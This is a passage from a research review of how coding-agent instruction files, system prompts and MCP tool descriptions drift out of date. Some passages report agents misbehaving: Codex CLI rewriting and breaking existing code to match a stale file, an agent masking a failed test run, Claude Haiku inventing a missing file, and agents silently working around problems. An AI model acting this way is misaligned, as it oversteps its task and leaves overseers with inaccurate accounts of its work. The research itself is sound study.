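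Fifteen contradictions in 1,262 changes is a rate of 1.2%. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers confirmed only cases that the model had flagged. If each change carried an independent 1.2% risk, a prompt would have about a one in five chance of acquiring a contradiction within 20 changes.

Few projects could have caught such a mistake by testing. The researchers tried to run the prompts from 101 projects before and after a documented change, but only seven projects had suitable tests or example inputs.

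Developers also rarely recorded what they had changed. Of 931 commits that altered a prompt, 204 (21.9%) mentioned it in the commit message, and 142 of those messages were as vague as "Update prompts". The other 62, or 7% of all 931 commits, gave some detail about what changed or why.

Professional teams do better at explaining changes to their prompts. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied the built-in instructions and tool descriptions of five coding agents. They installed 1,886 releases, gave each the same short request and intercepted what it sent to the model. For the four agents with public source code, they then traced changes in these texts to 496 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review) and individual commits. The developers gave a reason for changing the text in 48% of cases, explained only the accompanying code change in 42%,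 and gave no reason in 10%.

Review seems to make developers more likely to explain their changes. They gave no reason in 7% of pull requests, compared with 38% of commits made outside pull requests. The pull request form has a space for a description, and a reviewer may ask for one.

Prediction 5, that many changes would have no recorded reason, therefore holds, especially for the application prompts of 2024. The predicted large differences between teams are plausible but untested, since neither study compares individual teams.

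### Beyond coding agents

Nearly all this evidence comes from coding agents in public projects, where prompts are unusually easy to check. The instruction file is stored next to the code it describes, a program can check the names in it against that code, and the agent can correct the file while changing the code. The refund agent's system prompt, by contrast, covers damaged goods and delivery dates. The facts that could make it wrong are written in a policy document or known only to a manager, and the agent has access to neither.

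The best data on general-purpose assistants come from Anthropic, which publishes dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude chat products. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared 12 versions for Sonnet models and nine for the larger Opus models, covering July 2024 to May 2026. On average, Anthropic added about 840 words and removed about 480 between Sonnet versions, and added about 1,000 and removed about 420 between Opus versions. These are substantial revisions, given that five recent prompts the paper examined more closely averaged about 3,100 words.

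Frequent revision shows that Anthropic maintains the text, but not that the text is accurate. The published versions may also be incomplete. Patsakis and colleagues compared those five prompts with leaked versions, which were five to eight times as long, mainly because they contained tool instructions. Leaked texts may be altered or combined from several sources, but if these are roughly right, outsiders cannot see most of the text that might be out of date.

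The leaked prompts contain many details that will expire. The researchers counted 922 dates, web addresses, version numbers and model names in the 34,900-word prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent. Many were repeats, and the 753 mentions of models covered only 15 names. Nobody has checked how many of these details were wrong. In the full collection, 286 of the 407 prompts contained instructions to be both brief and thorough. Patsakis and colleagues warn that this does not prove a contradiction, because the short answers may be meant for simple questions and the long ones for difficult questions.

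An operator's instructions can also go out of date when the vendor changes something. Paixão and colleagues found that 29% of new releases changed the built-in instructions or tools of a coding agent. For a long time, Claude Code's built-in instructions told the model not to add comments to code unless asked. In later releases, they told it to match the amount of commenting in the existing code. A team might have written "always comment public functions" in its CLAUDE.md to counteract the old instruction. After the update, that line could produce more comments than the team wanted.

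None of these studies compares a customer-service prompt with the business policy behind it. Tafreshipour and colleagues come closest with their study of application prompts, but they looked for contradictions within a prompt, not for statements that had become untrue. Customer-service prompts could be more outdated than instruction files because nothing checks them automatically, or less so because they are often shorter and a small team may know them well.

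### Limits, distance and repair

There is little evidence on the other three predictions. None of these studies tests prediction 2, that a changed limit would escape notice more often than a changed input. The prompt that specifies both 150 and 400 lines shows that the problem occurs, but not how often.

According to Prediction 3, texts are less accurate the further they are from the code. Instruction files and READMEs had similar error rates, which fits the prediction but hardly tests it, because both are usually in the project's main folder. The low correction rate for Copilot instructions may weakly support the prediction, since developers keep that file in a separate `.github` folder, where they may be less likely to notice it. However, the teams that use Copilot may also differ in other ways.

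Prediction 6 was that reporting a mismatch would not be enough to get it repaired. None of the researchers sent reports to the projects and waited for a response. The closest evidence comes from teams that had themselves written that they were abandoning some old code. The team removing MUI cut its uses from 132 to 74 during the study. Another team had declared a package obsolete but still used it in 21 places at the end, the same number as when it wrote the rule. Both teams had a few months at most, so the second may not have started yet.

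## Why do prompts keep growing, and does recording reasons help?

Developers who edit an instruction file usually add to it, often because an agent has made a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a prohibition can keep affecting every run after the failure it was meant to prevent can no longer happen. By then, the person who added it may have forgotten why, and nobody else dares to delete it.

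Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* that this forgetting is the main cause of the growth, and tests written reasons as a remedy.

### Growth and wholesale rewrites

Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 GitHub projects. A program split each version of a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or Copilot file into single instructions and looked for each one in the next version. It allowed for small changes in wording, so that a rephrased instruction would not count as a deletion and an addition.

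On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life (+226%). The median increase was only about 19%, so a minority of fast-growing files accounts for much of the average. Projects that gained instructions outnumbered those that lost some by 2.4 to 1.

About half of all instructions eventually disappeared, and 67.2% of these disappearances came in wholesale rewrites, meaning commits that removed at least three quarters of a file. Lowering the threshold to half a file raises the share to about 77%. Under this looser definition, the median rewrite removed 46 instructions and added 14, and a quarter of the rewrites left the file empty. A developer who starts again from scratch doesn't have to know what each instruction is for, as they would to delete it individually.

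In 52 files with long enough histories, the first rewrite cut the median number of instructions by 73%, but the files then grew again. They grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and 4.8% after it, although the second percentage applies to a much smaller file.

Prompts do not always grow, however. Paixão and colleagues studied five coding agents, whose developers added about 306,000 characters to the built-in instructions and removed about 264,000. One agent, OpenCode, sent the model almost a quarter less text in its latest release than in its first.

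### Why forgetting would make a file grow

Unnecessary instructions are hard to find by trial and error. Suppose a prompt contains both "Answer in under 100 words" and "Keep replies to one short paragraph". Replies stay short if a developer deletes either one, so each looks unnecessary, but they get longer if he deletes both. To be certain, he would have to test every combination of instructions. The refund agent's five rules have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but a file with 39 instructions, the median in Chakrabarti's data, has about 550 billion. If he knows why somebody added an instruction, he only has to check whether that reason still applies.

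The model built on this idea measures an instruction's age, *a*, in commits to the file:

1. The chance that someone can still recover the reason for an instruction is e^(−*ba*), where *b* is the rate of forgetting.
2. A developer deletes an instruction only if he can recover the reason and finds the instruction unnecessary. If *s* is the chance that it is unnecessary, the chance of deletion at age *a* is *h*(*a*) = *s* × e^(−*ba*).
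3. To survive to age *a*, an instruction must escape deletion at every commit, which has a probability of (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*a*)).
4. Since *h*(*a*) shrinks so quickly, this product never falls to zero. It levels off at some share, *S*, of instructions that nobody ever deletes.
5. If developers add *A* instructions per commit, the file gains *A* × *S* permanent ones each time. It therefore grows in a straight line, even if the agent's work stays the same.

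Chakrabarti estimated from the file histories that *b* is 0.222. The half-life of a reason is the age at which e^(−*ba*) equals one half, which is ln 2 ÷ *b* = 0.693 ÷ 0.222 = 3.1 commits. The estimated share of instructions that nobody ever deletes individually is 74.5%. Together, these two numbers imply that *s* is about 0.072, which gives the following picture:

| Age in commits | Reason still recoverable | Chance of deletion at this commit | Still in the file |
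|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 51% | 3.7% | 87% |
| 6 | 26% | 1.9% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.08% | 75% |

Suppose a team adds five instructions per commit. After 40 commits, it has added 200, and about 149 of them (74.5%) are permanent. The file also contains about six recent instructions that somebody will later delete. After 80 commits, the file has 298 permanent instructions. If nobody forgot the reason for an instruction, the chance of deletion would stay at 7.2% per commit, and the file would level off at about 5 ÷ 0.072 = 69 instructions.

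The model leaves out complete rewrites. Some permanent instructions may also be worth keeping, such as "Run the tests before committing."

The half-life is also uncertain. A *b* of 0.222 means the chance of deletion falls by about 20% with each commit, but Chakrabarti measured a fall of only about 4% per commit across all the files together, which would make the half-life 16 commits. Combining projects may make the decline look slower, because projects with slow forgetting account for most of the late deletions. If the true *b* is below 0.222, the permanent share is probably smaller than 74.5%.

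### Other explanations

Chakrabarti found that the older an instruction was, the less likely developers were to delete it. This is good evidence that instructions don't disappear mainly because their requirements expire slowly and steadily, since older instructions would then have had more time to become obsolete and would be deleted more often. It is weaker evidence against expiry in general, because Ghimire and Damian found that statements about file paths go stale most often in their first month. If developers promptly deleted such statements, there would also be many early deletions and few late ones.

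The chance of deletion may fall with age because weak instructions are removed early and good ones remain. This would happen even if everyone remembered the reason for every instruction. A statistical model of this idea fitted the data worse than one with a constant chance of deletion. But among instructions that appeared in several projects, differences between instructions accounted for 31% of the decline with age, so part of the decline may come from the quality of the instructions.

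Developers might also have a fixed amount of time for maintenance, so each instruction in a longer file would get less attention. This seems partly true, since deletions rose by a factor of about 1.7, not 2, when a file doubled in size. But among files of equal size, older instructions were still less likely to be deleted.

Two other findings more directly support forgetting as an explanation. Authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, and the chance of deletion fell faster as instructions aged in files that several people had edited. But authors may feel freer to delete their own work, and Chakrabarti calls the comparison of shared files exploratory.

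Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues offer a little independent evidence. In their sample of 100 commits, those that deleted single lines came a median of 17 hours after the previous edit to an instruction file, compared with 55 hours for those that corrected instructions. Developers may delete soon after an edit because they still remember the reasons. However, the researchers interpret the quick deletions as local tidying, and there were only 15 of them.

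### An experiment with written reasons

Chakrabarti set up an artificial version of the problem because file histories cannot show whether a written reason would have led anyone to delete an instruction. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, such as "use no commas" or "write exactly four paragraphs". Chakrabarti hid these requirements and had a language model, acting as the maintainer, rediscover them.

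In each round, a second model answered a task using the maintainer's prompt, and a program tested the answer against two hidden requirements. The maintainer then received a vague complaint, such as "the response's word count is off", and could add or delete instructions. A new copy of the maintainer, with no memory of earlier rounds, took over in the next round.

Some maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction they added, recording the failure that had prompted it, how often that failure had recurred and which remedies had already failed. The next maintainer read the comments, but a program removed them before the prompt reached the second model.

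After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were 211.3% larger than the benchmark's original set of instructions, while prompts with comments were only 1.4% larger. For a task that began with two instructions, that means about six without comments and two with them. Answers from both kinds of prompt met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the prompts short without affecting the quality of the answers. The second model met 85.6% when given the original instructions, so neither group of maintainers came close to rediscovering everything.

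### Short prompts with irrelevant comments

A prompt can also be short because a maintainer has deleted necessary instructions. In a 15-round test, Chakrabarti gave some maintainers comments taken from other tasks. Their prompts ended up 0.2% smaller than the shortest set of instructions that still worked. Prompts with genuine comments ended up 12.7% larger than that set, and prompts without comments 56.0% larger.

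Prompts with irrelevant comments were the smallest, but they met about 38% of the requirements, compared with roughly 43% for prompts with genuine comments. The maintainers may have deleted useful instructions because the comments beside them made no sense. Genuine reasons seem to have helped the maintainers choose which instructions to keep, although the margins of error in this test are wide.

Chakrabarti also tried generic comments, such as "added to address a recurring issue seen earlier", in the 51-round test. These prompts ended 147.9% too large. The generic comments removed less than a third of the excess seen in prompts without comments. In another test, comments that described what a maintainer had tried but not how it turned out did no better than no comments.

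The maintainers who wrote genuine comments were also told to keep a rule if the failure it addressed had not returned and to delete it if the failure had continued. Chakrabarti gave the maintainers without comments no such advice, so the experiment tested written reasons together with a policy for using them. The content of the comments still mattered, because the reduction in size was 37% smaller when the comments left out how often a failure had recurred.

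### How far the experiment applies to real files

These tasks had two or three original instructions, compared with 39 in the median real file. After 15 rounds, uncommented prompts were 74% too large for tasks with two instructions, but only 15% too large for those with three. The growth also depended on poor feedback. When the feedback identified exactly which requirement the maintainer had missed, uncommented prompts ended only 3% too large. Real developers often have more information about a failure than the maintainers in the main experiment had, so they may need the comments less.

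Comments did not always stop the growth, either. Most of the experiments used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the maintainer. When the stronger Claude Opus 5 maintained the prompts, they grew to 6.7 times their original size without comments and to about 3.2 times with them. However, the share of requirements Opus 5 met was 8 percentage points higher with comments.

Deletion can also go too far. Across 552 runs of 15 rounds each, 12% of prompts with comments ended up empty, compared with 2% of prompts without comments. On the tasks where this happened, prompts with comments met 26% of the requirements and those without met 28%.

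Chakrabarti came closer to real use by testing prompts based on requests that people had written. Mixing in 16 irrelevant instructions cut the share of genuine requirements met from 66% to 42%. After three rounds of maintenance with comments, prompts met 62% of all the requirements, compared with 50% after maintenance without comments. A language model judged the answers, and the benefit was 8 percentage points instead of 12 with a second judge. However, the comments on the irrelevant instructions already recorded that those instructions had failed, so the maintainer hardly had to work out what to delete. In a small trial with instruction files from real projects, the agent followed instructions 17.7% better after pruning with comments.

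### A recorded reason is a trace link

Software engineers call the reasons behind a design its *design rationale*. Chakrabarti cites a 2006 study by LaToza and others, which found that recovering the reasons behind existing code was developers' most serious problem. Some teams therefore keep *architecture decision records*, in which they write down the reasons for a design when they choose it.

A recorded reason does the same for a prompt, by linking an instruction to its cause. The refund agent's rule R5, "Do not promise delivery dates", had no link to any tool or to the risk assessment. Its author might add a note:

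```html
<!-- Added 3 March: the agent promised delivery on Friday and
     the parcel came on Monday. Review this rule if the courier
     starts giving us live delivery times. -->
```

If the courier later provides live times, a developer can search for "courier" and find a rule that may no longer be needed. Without the note, the developer would see only a prohibition that might still be preventing complaints.

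Only 0.9% of the instructions in Chakrabarti's data included a reason. Files with recorded reasons had 33% fewer wholesale rewrites, but this may be because careful teams both record more reasons and let fewer useless instructions accumulate.

Claude Code users can already record reasons as comments in CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, Claude Code removes comments like the one above before loading the file into the model's context, but Claude can see them if it opens the file directly, as it might when editing it. The experiment used a similar arrangement. In one run where the second model also saw the comments, prompts ended 28.5% too large, and the answers were no better. Anthropic also offers an audit in which Claude looks for missing files, contradictions and instructions written for older models. Claude can find a missing file this way, but it would have difficulty judging a rule like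 R5 without knowing the reason for it.

A recorded reason can be false from the start if its author misunderstood the failure. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) advises maintainers to find out whether the instructions contributed to an agent's error before they add a rule. A reason can also become outdated, as code comments do. When a failure has not returned for a year, the rule may be preventing it or may have become unnecessary, and a note about the original failure cannot show which. A note is therefore more useful if it names a condition for reviewing the rule, such as the courier's live times. Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions and that teams not prune safety rules this way until someone has tested the method on them.

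## Do an agent's tools do what their descriptions say?

A model chooses its tools from their descriptions, normally without seeing the code, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no built-in check that the descriptions match the code. Many descriptions are code comments, since the standard MCP software can use the comment at the top of a Python function when the developer gives no separate description. If tool developers let comments go out of date as often as other programmers do, their agents will read outdated descriptions.

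### Seven kinds of mismatch

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a tool's functions, meaning the task it performs, from its effects on its surroundings, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

Here Φ stands for the functions and Ψ for the effects. A tool's functions must match its description exactly, but its effects need only be among those described. A tool whose description mentions a file change it never makes therefore passes the test for effects.

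Shi and colleagues illustrate seven kinds of inconsistency with a tool that searches files. The first four concern functions and the last three effects.

| Kind | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
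| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Heavy use of resources | "Search local files by name" | First builds an index of the whole disk |
| Changed state | "Search local files by name" | First gives every user full access to the folder |
| Data leak | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the search to a remote server |

Real tools had similar faults. According to its description, one tool asked for the user's approval before submitting an order to an exchange, but the code submitted the order immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

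The shop's refund tool, with its outdated 50-euro limit, would count as overclaimed.

### How the checker works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find these faults:

1. It finds each tool in a server's source code and extracts the name, input format and description.
2. It collects the tool's main function and the project's other functions that this one calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as web requests.
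3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent.
4. It separately asks the model whether they are *inconsistent*.
5. If both answers agree, including on the kind of fault, it accepts them. Otherwise, a third prompt has the model compare the two explanations and decide.

The two questions are logically equivalent, but the model answers them differently. On 400 real tools that the researchers had checked by hand, the model found 47% of the faults when asked only whether the texts were consistent. When asked only whether the texts were inconsistent, it found all the faults, but 21% of its reports were false alarms. The full procedure had a precision of 96.00% and a recall of 97.46%, and it needed the third prompt for 38% of the tools.

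That recall is too high for tools in general. Half of the 400 tools came from those that DCIChecker had flagged and half from those it had passed, whereas in the full survey it passed about eight tools for each one it flagged. Scaling up the test results gives a lower figure:

- DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools. At 96% precision, about 1,831 of these were real faults.
- It passed 15,123 tools. The researchers found faults in five of the 200 they checked from this group (2.5%), which suggests about 378 missed faults.
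- The recall is therefore about 1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378) = 83%.

Since this estimate depends on just five missed faults, the true recall could be anywhere from about 68% to 92%.

### One tool in ten

The survey covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 public MCP servers written in Python. DCIChecker found inconsistent descriptions for 9.93% of the tools, and 35.00% of the servers had at least one. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. Among tools with a description, DCIChecker flagged 11.2%, and correcting for false alarms and missed faults raises the estimate to about 13%. Overclaimed functions were the most common kind of inconsistency, at 35.4% of cases, and undeclared effects made up 24.8%.

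Suppose an agent has ten tools, each with an independent 9.93% chance of an inconsistent description. The chance that at least one is inconsistent is

1 − (1 − 0.0993)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.35 = 65%

But faults cluster within servers. The 183 servers (8.27%) with three or more inconsistent tools accounted for 60.30% of all cases. The surveyed servers had 8.7 tools on average, so if an agent takes all ten of its tools from one server, its risk of having at least one inconsistent tool is closer to the 35% found for whole servers. If the tools come from ten unrelated servers, 65% is the better estimate. The expected number of inconsistent tools is about one in both cases, but an agent using a single server is more likely to have either none or several.

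A team that finds one wrong description should therefore check the server's other tools and look for the same kind of fault. In servers with more than one inconsistent tool, 66% of those tools had their server's most common kind of fault, perhaps because the developer reused a template or repeated a habit.

These percentages give every tool the same weight regardless of how many people use it, and many tools may have no users. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers from another part of the MCP ecosystem, and only 195 worked without repairs or passwords.

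Prediction 3 was that tool descriptions would be more accurate than instruction files because they are closer to the code. The survey gives this little support, since about one description in ten was inconsistent, while 2.2% of the paths in instruction files were wrong. The two rates are hard to compare, though, because a path only has to exist to be correct, whereas a description can contain several statements and can also be vague or leave something out.

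### What descriptions leave out

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for 18 kinds of fault in the descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers. The most common was a tool name shared with other tools, with 7,894 cases. A model connected to several servers may then have to choose between two tools called `read_file`. In 3,449 cases the description gave the wrong meaning for an input, and in 3,093 it did not explain what the tool returns.

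Wang and colleagues then tested whether better descriptions changed the choices of a small model, GPT-4o-mini. They wrote different descriptions for the same code and made 1,000 requests. The model chose a tool 17.8% of the time when the description clearly explained what it did and when to use it, compared with 6.2% when it did not. Among servers that did the same job, the one with a description that met the researchers' standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The model had only the text to go on, so a well-written false description would probably have done well too. Developers therefore have a reason to exaggerate as well as to improve their descriptions.

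Warnings are much rarer than explanations of what a tool is for. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found security guidance in only 7% of 1,856 tool descriptions. MCP lets developers add labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but Afsar found that 58.8% of the tools on the working servers had none. Developers labelled either all of a server's tools or none.

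The labels that do exist are often uninformative. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools on live remote servers. Of these, 65.8% had a label stating whether the tool's changes might be destructive, but that label has no meaning for a tool that only reads data. Only 12.9% of the tools both had the label and could change something.

### From reading to acting

Missing warnings matter more as agents gain tools that change things. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into those that read data, analyse it, or act on outside systems, for example by editing files or sending emails. Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, though they made up only 36% of published tools. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a computer. The number of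 servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. Many downloads may also come from developers who were only experimenting. The study did not follow individual servers or agents over time, so it does not show how many agents could at first only read and later gained the ability to act.

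For an agent that did, an old purpose statement could be badly wrong. Suppose the shop's agent had started with only `look_up_order`, and its purpose statement had said "The agent answers questions about orders and cannot change anything." The second half would have become false when the shop added `issue_refund`. At least somebody would have approved that tool, and could have checked the purpose statement then.

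The same sentence can become false without any such decision. In an update, a server's developer may add a tool that can take actions, and an application that accepts every tool on the server will then offer it to the model. The tool may then run without a person's approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that only 37.2% of 1,723 applications required approval before a tool ran. A browser tool can also make the sentence false, because an agent that has it for reading web pages can often use it to fill in forms.

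The statement could also be false from the start if a supposedly read-only tool has an undeclared effect. Undeclared effects were the main fault in about 470 of the tools that Shi and colleagues surveyed, or 2.5% of the total. Some of these tools only used too many resources, but others changed files or sent data elsewhere. Because descriptions may omit such effects, a team that wants to promise customers a read-only agent has to examine the code or the agent's access rights, and repeat the check when the tools change.

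### Did the description drift, or was it always wrong?

A one-time survey cannot show when a description became wrong. If a description mentions cloud files but the code searches only local ones, the developer may have planned the cloud search and never built it, or may have removed it last month. Shi and colleagues suspect that many overclaimed functions were planned but never built, which would fit prediction 4, that some rules are false from the start. However, they did not check earlier versions. They also name outdated documentation as a cause, but did not measure how common it is.

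Dated records can show whether a verdict on a description was already outdated when it was issued or became outdated later. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) used them to examine an automatic scanner's verdicts on the descriptions of servers in the official MCP registry. Of the scanner's 18,543 current verdicts, 747 concerned text that the registry no longer published. The dates showed that 379 of these were outdated when issued, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. The other 368 became outdated later, when developers changed their descriptions.

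The registry can't be used to do the same for tools, because its format has no place for tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 72,606 version records there and found none. The registry does store a short description of each server. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 36.43% had a description that changed at some point. Bharti found a much lower rate, with 3.32% of descriptions changing within 30 days, but that figure covers a shorter time and includes servers with only one version. Neither figure measures how often the tools themselves changed.

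*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers from NPM. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%. Changes to tool descriptions were among the most common edits, so developers do maintain them. However, Liu and colleagues did not test whether each description matched the code of its own version. Running a checker like DCIChecker on every version would show which descriptions were wrong in the first release and which became wrong later. DCIChecker would have to be adapted first, because it reads Python and NPM mainly distributes JavaScript.

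Even a complete set of versions would miss some changes. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. The behaviour of seven tools changed, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. A tool often passes requests to an outside service, and if the company that runs the service changes it, the tool's description can become wrong without any change to the tool's code or version history.

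## What does an agent do when its instructions are wrong?

Coding agents usually follow a wrong instruction unless following it is impossible. If an instruction file requires an outdated way of writing code, the agent writes new code that way, often after noticing that the rest of the project does it differently. If the file names a folder that no longer exists, the agent finds another way to finish the task and doesn't correct the file.

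### A file that the code contradicts

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file told the agent to report progress with `print`, while every module used Python's logging tools. Each project came with working tests and a request for a new feature, and building the feature meant choosing between the conventions four or five times. There were 16 kinds of choice, such as how to store amounts of money or signal errors. For each kind, the file prescribed one option and the code followed the other in some projects, and the two were swapped in others, so a model's own preference could not decide the result.

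Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each built every feature four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to list the disagreements in its final reply.

| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
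|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code typically ended with a note that the older modules "go against CLAUDE.md", so it had detected the mismatch and treated the code as wrong. It followed the file less than half the time only for choices about money and configuration settings.

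Codex CLI seldom mentioned the conflict. In 20 runs it changed the old code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. In one of them, Codex CLI replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain text constants, as the file required, and the tests could no longer find `Column`.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had already found the same obedience in a different set-up in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They gave agents a written coding standard and a project whose code contradicted it on up to ten points. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every contested point, even when it required the worse practice, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors.

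Mohammadi and colleagues then found that agents wrote code the better way 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with a bad one. They conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place. The agents also learned little from the code alone. The existing code used the better form throughout, but without a written standard the agents copied it only a third of the time.

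### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute the obedience to how each text reaches the model. Claude Code places CLAUDE.md in a user message and adds that the model must follow these instructions exactly. Codex CLI also places AGENTS.md in a user message, but without the emphasis. The project's code reaches the model only as tool output, after the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, because otherwise anyone could take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. A line in CLAUDE.md that merely describes the code therefore outranks the code itself.

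This would also explain why one sentence reversed the result. The sentence is itself an instruction, so an agent that follows the code is now obeying an instruction. It is also the only part of the file that covers this kind of conflict.

The account is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. The researchers would have needed to deliver the same rule once as an instruction and once as tool output. The earlier study complicates the account because its standard was an ordinary project file, `STYLE.md`, which the agents presumably had to open with a tool. However, each task told the agents to reread that file, which may have given it the authority of an instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues left open whether authority, the written form or the order of reading made the difference.

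### Instructions that fail when followed

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from real projects. All three were correct until developers moved some files, and all three survived later edits, in one case 13 of them.

- In pyflow, the file gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests, but the tests had moved to another folder.
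- In cog, it named the wrong file as the location of an important piece of code.
- In aghub, it told developers to put a new component in a folder that no longer existed.

The researchers put small bugs into these projects and had Claude Code repair them, running on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent worked on each of 22 bugs with the outdated line, with a corrected line and with no line, for a total of 732 runs including repeats.

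| | Runs that used the old path, outdated line | Corrected line | Line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the file contained. Someone who checked only the repaired code would have concluded that the outdated lines did no harm.

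With the outdated test command, Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. More seriously, in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the repair ran no tests. The test program exited with an error because the folder was missing, but the agent had passed the output through `tail`, which shows only the last lines, so the combined command counted as successful. Sonnet then needed further attempts to test its repair. For Haiku, and for the other two outdated lines, the researchers found no clear overall difference in effort.

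The effect of an outdated line depended on the task. Every repair ended with a test, so nearly every agent used the test command. Agents consulted the aghub procedure mainly when the bug report was vague. No task required the file named in cog's instructions, and no agent looked for it.

After following the wrong path, agents recovered in 130 of 133 runs, usually by searching the project. They mentioned the outdated line in only 21 final replies, never suggested correcting it and never edited an instruction file. They had been asked to fix a bug, so leaving the documentation alone was arguably what they were told to do. But the next agent would have the same problem. Two wasted calls matter little in one session, but they add up to 1,000 over 500 sessions, and fixing the problem takes only a one-line edit.

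Deleting the line only partly helped. In aghub, some agents guessed the old folder from how the code was arranged. In pyflow, Sonnet needed as many calls with no test command as with the wrong one, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

### Why one study found bad code and the other wasted work

Both studies used Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, so the model does not explain why their results differ. They differ because of what happens when the agent follows the wrong instruction. A command for a missing folder fails, so the agent has to find the right folder before it can finish. But code that follows an outdated convention can still work. For example, code that reports progress with `print` runs without an error, so nothing forces the agent to reconsider.

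The refund agent showed the same difference. Someone would notice a lowered limit in the code when a refund was first rejected, but might not notice a raised one.

The two kinds of mistake also need different checks. A program can detect that `tests/ifds` is missing without deciding whether the instruction file or the code is right. When the instruction file requires `print` and the code uses logging, a program can report the difference, but somebody has to know which one the team wants.

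Agents may also be less likely to mention a problem they have already worked around. Sonnet reported the problem in 79 of 80 runs when conventions disagreed, but in only 17 of the 71 runs in which it used a missing path. In one set of 20 runs, it usually found the test folder missing while checking a finished repair, and it mentioned this in 17 of them. In another 20 runs, it found the folder missing earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it.

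Sometimes an agent cannot work around a missing file because the file holds information that exists nowhere else. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by deleting eight files with values that the agents needed. In all eight trials, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI did not and produced a wrong result. Claude Haiku invented the missing file in three of eight trials. A team therefore can't rely on every agent to report when its instructions refer to something that no longer exists.

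### When the code is what should change

Xu and Wu recommend that users add their sentence now and that the makers of coding agents build the same rule into their products. In their experiment, the file was always out of date, so following the code was always right. Real projects also contain rules that were false from the start because they describe what the team wants the code to become. Among the dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian checked, these were far more common than rules that had once been true and become outdated.

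One of their examples was the team that banned the MUI library while its own code still used it. An agent that prefers existing code would find 132 examples of MUI and probably add another, which is what the rule is meant to prevent. Nobody has tested this case. In the 40 test projects, though, the feature requests did not mention conventions, so an agent had little evidence of whether the file or the code was out of date. It would probably follow the old code about as readily in a project that was trying to replace it.

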